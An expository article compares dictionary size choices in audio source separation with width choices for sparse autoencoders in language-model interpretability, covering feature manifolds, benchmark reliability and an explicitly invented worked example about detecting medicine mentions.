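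In *Adaptive harmonic time-frequency decomposition of audio using shift-invariant PLCA*, Fuentes, Badeau and Richard build each note from narrow groups of overtones, as Vincent and colleagues do, and then shift the result to the right pitch. The overtone strengths and the pitch can both vary during a note, which suits singing better than letting only one of them vary. *Harmonic Adaptive Latent Component Analysis of Audio and Application to Music Transcription* applies the same idea to transcription.

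### Concepts that need more than one direction

An SAE atom is a single direction that its activation can only scale. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found concepts that don't fit this form. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the hidden vectors for the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, as do those for the months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation divides it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together.

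They argue that a sparsity penalty makes an SAE use many atoms for such a feature. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Four atoms, pointing east, north, west and south, can rebuild every day exactly, but most days need two of them, and the average L1 is 1.27. With one atom per day, only one atom is active at a time and L1 is 1. The penalty is therefore lower with seven atoms than with four, although both dictionaries cover the same plane.

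If a concept fills the whole circle and only one atom can be active at a time, the number of atoms needed depends on the accuracy required. Keeping every error to at most 10% of the radius takes 32 atoms, and keeping it to at most 1% takes 315. With two active atoms, the original four are enough for any accuracy. Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that if a feature has d dimensions and at most k < d atoms may be active for it, the number of atoms needed for an error ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d − k)/k).

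Their test on artificial data shows the effect in trained TopK SAEs. When they lowered the total number of active atoms from 64 to 32, the number of atoms that shared a typical 16-dimensional feature rose from 32 to 647. For 4-dimensional features, it stayed near 8. This supports the argument that a tight limit on active atoms can cause splitting, though reconstruction also got worse.

### Atoms spent on tiling

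Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask what this means for wide dictionaries. A feature manifold is a curve or surface that a concept's hidden vectors fill, and tiling means covering it with atoms that each respond to a small region. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a way of dividing N atoms among features so as to minimize

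Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ is the number of atoms assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains when it occurs. One atom is enough for a feature with only one direction. If all features were like this, a dictionary with N atoms would cover the N most common ones. But a feature that forms a manifold can keep taking up atoms, because each extra atom lowers the loss a little.

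Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1 + α), and the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when n atoms represent it. If α is smaller than β, the number of features an SAE finds grows in proportion to its total number of atoms, N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many atoms would find only five times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with a small β and every other feature had one direction, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features.

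In small SAEs trained on artificial manifolds, spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 atoms. But when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension. This matters because real features probably vary in strength.

Tiling may help less because an SAE atom has a flat boundary, so it can't respond to the same narrow arc at every strength, or radius. An atom that becomes active when its score passes 0.8 covers 37 degrees on either side of its direction at radius 1 and 66 degrees at radius 2. At radius 0.5 it is never active.

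Michaud and colleagues leave open whether tiling wastes many atoms in real SAEs. They suggest that α could be 0.5 to 0.7, based on activation frequencies in two Gemma Scope SAEs. But the slopes they measured were −0.57 and −0.74, and in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative. The estimate therefore gives little support to the pessimistic case. They also looked for tightly packed atoms and found few. In one SAE with 262,000 atoms, every very closely paired atom they examined had a dead nearest neighbour.

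That search could miss coarser tiling, since seven evenly spaced atoms for the days would have a similarity of only 0.62 to their neighbours. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured the spread more directly. They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many atoms it took to rebuild known manifolds, such as colours, temperatures and years. All five types spread each manifold over many more atoms than it has dimensions. For the manifold of years, most of the SAEs had some atoms for the decade and others for the last digit, which became active every ten years.

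The atoms also overlapped, so they formed neither a compact set of axes nor a clean tiling. Bhalla and colleagues still recovered some manifolds by grouping atoms whose activity was strongly linked, including atoms that were rarely active together. Comparing decoder directions for similarity, as Engels and colleagues had done to find the circles, did not separate the groups in this test.

### Seven days or a continuous circle

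A circle in a plot doesn't show that every point on it has a meaning. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the hidden vector of a weekday around the circle in equal steps near the start of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. When they repeated the experiment near the end of the model, the output changed more smoothly, which may be why earlier work found the circle continuous.

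Gupta and colleagues also looked for something that might fill the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases about early or late hours shift a day's vector toward its neighbour. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this, but clock times shifted the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the vector toward the centre of the circle instead of along the edge.

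So one atom per day may be a fair description of weekdays rather than a fault, though it would still omit the calendar order and whatever the days share. However, weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous concepts such as colour.

### SAE atoms with several directions

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace SAE, described earlier for its pruning penalty, is the closest SAE counterpart to the flexible audio atoms. It limits how many groups of directions can be active at once. An active group can represent any point in its subspace, so a circle needs only one group with two directions.

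The GPT-2 Small experiment compared a subspace SAE that had 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token, against ordinary SAEs that had 24,576 atoms, with 120 active. For each measure, the table shows the subspace SAE's score and the best score among three ordinary designs (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka).

| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | Subspace SAE |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption, all main atoms inactive | 21.4% | 8.7% |
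| Average absorption in ten families, such as months and colours | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy in predicting activity from a description | 88.4% | 83.2% |
| Language model's performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |

The accuracy in identifying members is good evidence of less splitting, because every SAE was limited to six directions per family. One group was usually enough to identify which month or colour the text mentioned, while six ordinary atoms often were not. The family absorption result is weaker evidence, since the test scored whole groups for the subspace SAE but single atoms for the others. The first-letter test scored single directions for every SAE. Matryoshka did no better than BatchTopK on that test, although it had greatly reduced absorption on Gemma 2 2B, so the size of the advantage may depend on the model and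 settings.

Absorption also depends on group size. Cutting each group from six directions to two raised average absorption in the families from 24% to 43%, but only from 11% to 14% for first letters. However, larger groups can merge concepts. One group responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied different regions inside it. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that this merging makes a group harder to describe in words, which would explain its lower score on that measure.

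An SAE could also borrow the idea of atoms that last over time. A convolutive atom for text would cover several consecutive tokens, but a fixed-length template would probably suit only set phrases, since the same idea can take three words or ten. *Temporal sparse autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) also uses the order of tokens. The piano templates suggest a demanding test for any such design, training it on one kind of text and checking whether its atoms still match the same concepts in another.

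## Testing a dictionary and choosing its size for a use

A dictionary, with either fixed or flexible atoms, must be tested to see if it has found the right parts. Audio engineers can compare a program's output with the true sources. Researchers who train SAEs have no such reference, so they rely on several indirect tests, and the width that scores best often differs between tests.

### Scores for separated sounds

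*30+ Years of Source Separation Research* (2025) describes the standard scores for audio, which divide each separated signal into the target, interference left over from the other sources, and artifacts that the program has introduced. Park, Shin and Lee (2018), in *Separation of Instrument Sounds using Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Spectral Envelope Constraints*, give formulas for three ratios, all in decibels:

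- The signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR) is 10 log₁₀ of the target's energy divided by the energy of the interference and artifacts together.
- The signal-to-interference ratio (SIR) is 10 log₁₀ of the target's energy divided by the energy of the interference.
- The signal-to-artifacts ratio (SAR) is 10 log₁₀ of the energy of the target and interference together divided by the energy of the artifacts.

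Suppose a program separates a clarinet from a piano. Its clarinet output contains the target with an energy of 100, leftover piano with an energy of 4 and artifacts with an energy of 1, and the three parts are uncorrelated. The SDR is 13.0 dB, the SIR 14.0 dB and the SAR 20.2 dB. Most of the error comes from the piano, so the engineer should look for piano atoms in the clarinet's group.

The scores also depend on which differences from the true source count as errors. The standard toolbox allows the true source to be filtered before it is compared with the output. A critique titled *SDR* (2018) points out that a program could therefore delete some frequencies and still get a nearly infinite score. It recommends a scale-invariant SDR, which ignores only differences in volume. *Music Demixing Challenge 2021* (2021) ranked its entries with a simpler version that counts every difference as an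 error. An otherwise perfect copy of the clarinet at half volume scores 6 dB on that version, but its scale-invariant SDR is infinite. SDR figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### A size sweep with known instruments

Park and colleagues used these scores to compare dictionary sizes. Each ten-second test clip mixed two instruments, with ten notes from each at random positions. Each instrument had 20, 40 or 100 atoms. The program modeled each atom as a set of overtones multiplied by a smooth envelope that represents the instrument's resonances.

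In the informed version, the program took each instrument's envelope from another recording of the same kind of instrument. In the blind version, it divided the atoms into two groups and made the atoms in each group share that group's average envelope. The table gives the average SDR in decibels. The "sparse start" squares the random starting numbers, which makes most of them small.

| Method | 20 atoms per instrument | 40 | 100 |
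|---|---|---|---|
| Known envelopes | 5.56 | 5.55 | 5.59 |
| Blind, ordinary start | 2.50 | 3.05 | 3.14 |
| Blind, sparse start | 3.02 | 3.16 | 3.34 |
| Spiertz and Gnann's second NMF | 2.46 | 2.88 | 3.03 |

Dictionary size made almost no difference when the envelopes were known, even though the largest dictionary had ten atoms for every note. The blind version with the ordinary initialization improved by 0.64 dB as the dictionary grew, mostly with the first doubling. But with 100 atoms it still scored more than 2 dB below the version with known envelopes and 20 atoms, so information about the instruments helped far more than extra atoms. A better initialization helped the blind version about as much as doubling the dictionary, adding 0.52 dB at 20 atoms.

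The sweep doesn't show what happens when a dictionary is too small, because even 20 atoms per instrument is two per note. The flat result in the top row also doesn't hold for all sounds. In the speech experiments by Smaragdis and colleagues, learned dictionaries got worse beyond about 80 atoms per speaker.

Reconstruction error could not have been the basis for choosing the size here. The lowest achievable error never rises as the dictionary grows, and the error doesn't depend on how atoms are grouped by instrument. If a program rebuilds a mixture perfectly, swapping the groups of a clarinet atom and a piano atom leaves the sum unchanged and the error at zero, but makes both separated instruments worse.

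SDR doesn't detect copies or fragments, because they don't change the sum of an instrument's atoms. An engineer who wants one atom per note for transcription therefore has to compare the atoms' activity with the written music.

### Tests for sparse autoencoders

The most widely used collection of SAE tests is SAEBench. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 atoms. They scored each one in eight ways. Five of the scores have clear results on width:

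- Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the hidden vector. A score of 1 means no loss, and 0 is as bad as setting the vector to zero.
- For automated interpretability, a language model describes an atom in words and then uses the description to predict which texts activate it.
- The absorption score measures gaps in the atoms for first letters.
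- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has confused two properties, such as profession and gender. It measures how much the classifier improves when a few atoms for the unwanted property are set to zero.
- Sparse probing trains a classifier for a named concept on only one or a few atoms.

| Test | Faults it can miss | Width that does best |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Splits, compounds and gaps that leave the sum intact | Widest |
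| Automated interpretability | Atoms that are easy to describe but that the model doesn't use | Widest |
| Absorption | Gaps in concepts other than spelling | Narrowest, though width matters little for Matryoshka SAEs |
| Spurious correlation removal | Faults in concepts outside its two data sets | Narrowest for most types, widest for Matryoshka SAEs |
| Sparse probing | Faults in concepts that nobody has labelled | Little difference |

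The best width therefore depends on the use. A wide dictionary suits a user who wants accurate reconstructions and atoms that are easy to describe, while a narrow or nested one suits a user who needs a general atom without gaps. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this trade-off to feature splitting. They also trained every width on the same amount of text and suggest that larger dictionaries may benefit from more text, so some of the wide dictionaries' faults could come from too little training.

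The tests can be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each of six tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. He used the spread in scores to calculate how far apart the scores from two single runs must be before the difference is unlikely to be chance. This threshold was 0.035 for SAEBench's original one-atom probing test, which uses five data sets, and 0.004 for a newer version with 113. It was 0.016 for automated interpretability.

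The spurious correlation removal test has a more serious fault. Chanin built a dictionary from the true features of artificial data and gave it exact activations, yet it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. At some settings, the score also fell during training. He advises researchers not to use this test or a related one, targeted probe perturbation. His findings weaken the SAEBench result on width for this test, but not the result for absorption, which he did not examine.

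Even a reliable test can rank the wrong design first if each design is trained only once. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in their number of nested levels, with three random starts each. On several scores, a different version scored best with each random start. He did not vary the width, but small score differences between widths call for the same caution.

### Known features and simple baselines

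Artificial data allows a direct check, as isolated recordings do in audio. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated 768-dimensional vectors from 16,384 features, most of them arranged in trees of parents and children. They trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and measured how well each atom's activity predicted its closest feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the data less well than most other types. Linear probes trained on the true labels reached 0.974. The SAEs that choose atoms one at a time reconstructed the data best but matched the features poorly.

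One of their scores, uniqueness, can expose copies. Each atom is matched to its most similar feature, and the score is the number of different features matched divided by the number of atoms. If four atoms match features A, A, B and C, the uniqueness is 0.75. A perfect score doesn't rule out compounds, because an atom that blends A with a little of B still counts as a match for A.

An SAE can fail to find the features even when its width is right, so poor recovery does not by itself show that the width is wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave their SAEs exactly 3,200 atoms and the correct average number of active atoms. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other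 three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of which were among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs trained on real language models with versions in which part of the network stayed random or nearly random. In one version, every decoder direction kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing facts. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's features.

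This weakness may even favour wide dictionaries, because probing with one atom picks the best candidate in the dictionary, and more atoms give more chances of a chance match. A fair comparison therefore needs a partly random SAE of the same width. The rest of each partly random SAE still learned from the data, so these controls do not show that training achieves nothing. Shi and colleagues also point to a test of precise edits to GPT-2's behaviour, on which an SAE with a random decoder did much worse than trained ones.

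A practical test of an SAE is to compare it with a simpler tool. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE atoms with probes on the hidden vectors themselves, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The probes on hidden vectors did better on average, including when training data was scarce or partly mislabelled. SAE width had little effect, but SAEs with more active atoms per token did better.

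In one example, an atom for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, which means that a text containing the phrase almost always scored higher than one without it. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, and the atom was not active on the French phrase at all. For a user who needs the concept in every language, this atom is only a fragment of it, and a test in English alone would miss the gap.

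### How audio left the question behind

Audio engineers eventually stopped having to choose K for most separation work, because a neural network can learn to produce each instrument's track directly from the mixture if it is trained on songs with separate tracks. *The 2018 Signal Separation Evaluation Campaign* (2018) released a collection of such songs, MUSDB18, with almost ten hours of music, and described deep learning as the state of the art. *Neural separation of observed and unobserved distributions* (2018) compared methods on the same collection and found that NMF did worst, because its simple atoms did not generalize well from one song to another.

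Designers still choose how many internal units a network has, but they don't have to work out which units make up the drums. Training compares the network's drum track with the true one, so the network can use its units in any way that produces the right sound. This made it possible to separate sounds without choosing a dictionary size, but it left open how many parts a sound has.

The number of outputs a separation network has now depends on the labels in its training data. MUSDB18 has only four classes: vocals, drums, bass and everything else. A network of any size trained on those classes puts a piano and a guitar in the same output. *Fast accuracy estimation of deep learning based multi-class musical source separation* (2020) found that networks can also separate other instruments, but only if they are trained on songs with separate tracks for those instruments.

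By 2025, Apple's music software could split a finished song into four parts, and other developers offered separate outputs for piano, strings, winds, guitar and synthesizer. Meta's SAM Audio, released in December 2025, lets the user choose which sound to extract by describing it in words, selecting it in a video or marking when it occurs. The user's request determines what counts as one source, so the system is of little help in finding a sound that nobody thinks to ask for.

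### Substitutes for isolated sources

A linear probe for a named concept has the same strength and limit. Researchers have found partial substitutes for isolated sources, mostly in narrow settings.

In board games, such as the chess used to test Matryoshka SAEs, the rules determine where the pieces are after every move, so the correct answers are known. Shi and colleagues review an earlier chess study that scored how well single SAE atoms classified properties of the board. The best SAEs scored 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes and 0.11 for SAEs trained on a model with random weights. Dictionaries with 8,192 atoms also did better on tests of the board than those with 4,096, although the usual scores for reconstruction and sparsity did not distinguish the two sizes.

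Even here, a high score can be misleading. The SAEs scored 0.52 at reconstructing the board from the model's first layer, but most of that came from pieces that had not yet moved. When the researchers left those pieces out, the score fell to 0.01.

Pairs of prompts are another substitute. In "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". A researcher can change one name, copy the resulting hidden vector into the original run and record how the prediction changes. The researcher then tests whether changing a few SAE atoms has the same effect. This test is the closest to swapping one instrument in a mix, and the random decoder did badly on it. But two names differ in more than one feature, and few concepts fit such a template.

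It may also be possible to make the count depend less on the chosen size. Shi and colleagues describe a method that splits a model's weights, instead of its hidden vectors, into components. It penalizes the network if removing any combination of supposedly unimportant components changes the output. When they varied the starting number of components from half to four times the usual number, about 6,500 to 7,000 remained active each time. For the SAE-like dictionaries in the same comparison, the number of active components grew with dictionary size. The stable count comes from one small language model and may not be correct, because removing some combinations of "unimportant" components still changed the output drastically.

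### A procedure and an invented example

Without a general reference, it makes more sense to choose a size for a particular use than to look for the true number of features. The evidence from both fields supports the following steps:

1. State the use, choose a measure of success, and include a simple baseline such as a linear probe.
2. Train at least three widths from at least three random starts each, with the same average number of active atoms. If possible, repeat this at another level of sparsity.
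3. Look for copies by replacing pairs of similar atoms with one atom. If the error hardly changes, the second atom was redundant.
4. Look for gaps in examples that contain the concept but don't activate its atom, and note which atoms are active instead.
5. Look for merges in examples that contain only one of two concepts that usually occur together.
6. Compare the result with a group of atoms and with a nested dictionary.
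7. Report the width, sparsity, layer and number of runs with every claim about a feature.

The rest of this example, including its figures, is invented. A hospital researcher wants one atom that is active whenever a message to a chatbot mentions a medicine, and to see which other atoms are active at the same time. She trains SAEs at three widths, each with 60 active atoms per token, and uses one set of messages to pick the best atom in each. She then tests these three atoms on 1,000 new messages that mention a medicine and 1,000 that mention only an illness.

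| Method (invented results) | Variance explained | Medicine messages caught, with range over three runs | Illness-only messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 atoms | 70% | 88% (86–90%) | 31% |
| 16,384 atoms | 76% | 83% (80–86%) | 6% |
| 65,536 atoms | 81% | 55% (41–68%) | 2% |
| 65,536 atoms, grouped | 81% | 86% (84–88%) | 4% |
| 65,536 atoms, nested | 79% | 82% (80–84%) | 5% |
| Linear probe | – | 95% | 3% |

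The widest dictionary reconstructs best, but its medicine atom misses almost half the messages, and most of the missed ones name aspirin or insulin, which have their own atoms. The wide range suggests the size of the gap depends on the random start. She also finds two atoms for dosages with a cosine similarity of 0.97. Replacing them with one barely changes the error, so they are copies and don't affect her task.

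The narrowest of the three ordinary dictionaries catches the most medicine messages, but its atom merges medicines with illnesses. The two usually occur together in everyday messages, so she needed the illness-only set to detect the merging.

Grouping the wide dictionary's main atom with 30 atoms for particular medicines closes most of the gap, but she chose those atoms using a list of known medicines. For medicines not on the list, the group detects 57%, while the single atom from the middle dictionary detects 81%.

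The ranges for the middle and nested dictionaries overlap, so her test can't distinguish them. She chooses 16,384 atoms because she needs only the general concept. If she also wanted atoms for particular medicines, the nested dictionary would be the better choice. If the hospital needed only an alarm, it should use the probe.

She reports that a layer-12 SAE with 16,384 atoms, 60 of them active per token, has an atom that responds to 83% of messages about medicines (80–86% over three runs) and to 6% of messages about illness alone. She also reports that the best single atom in an ordinary SAE four times as wide responded to only 55% of the messages about medicines.
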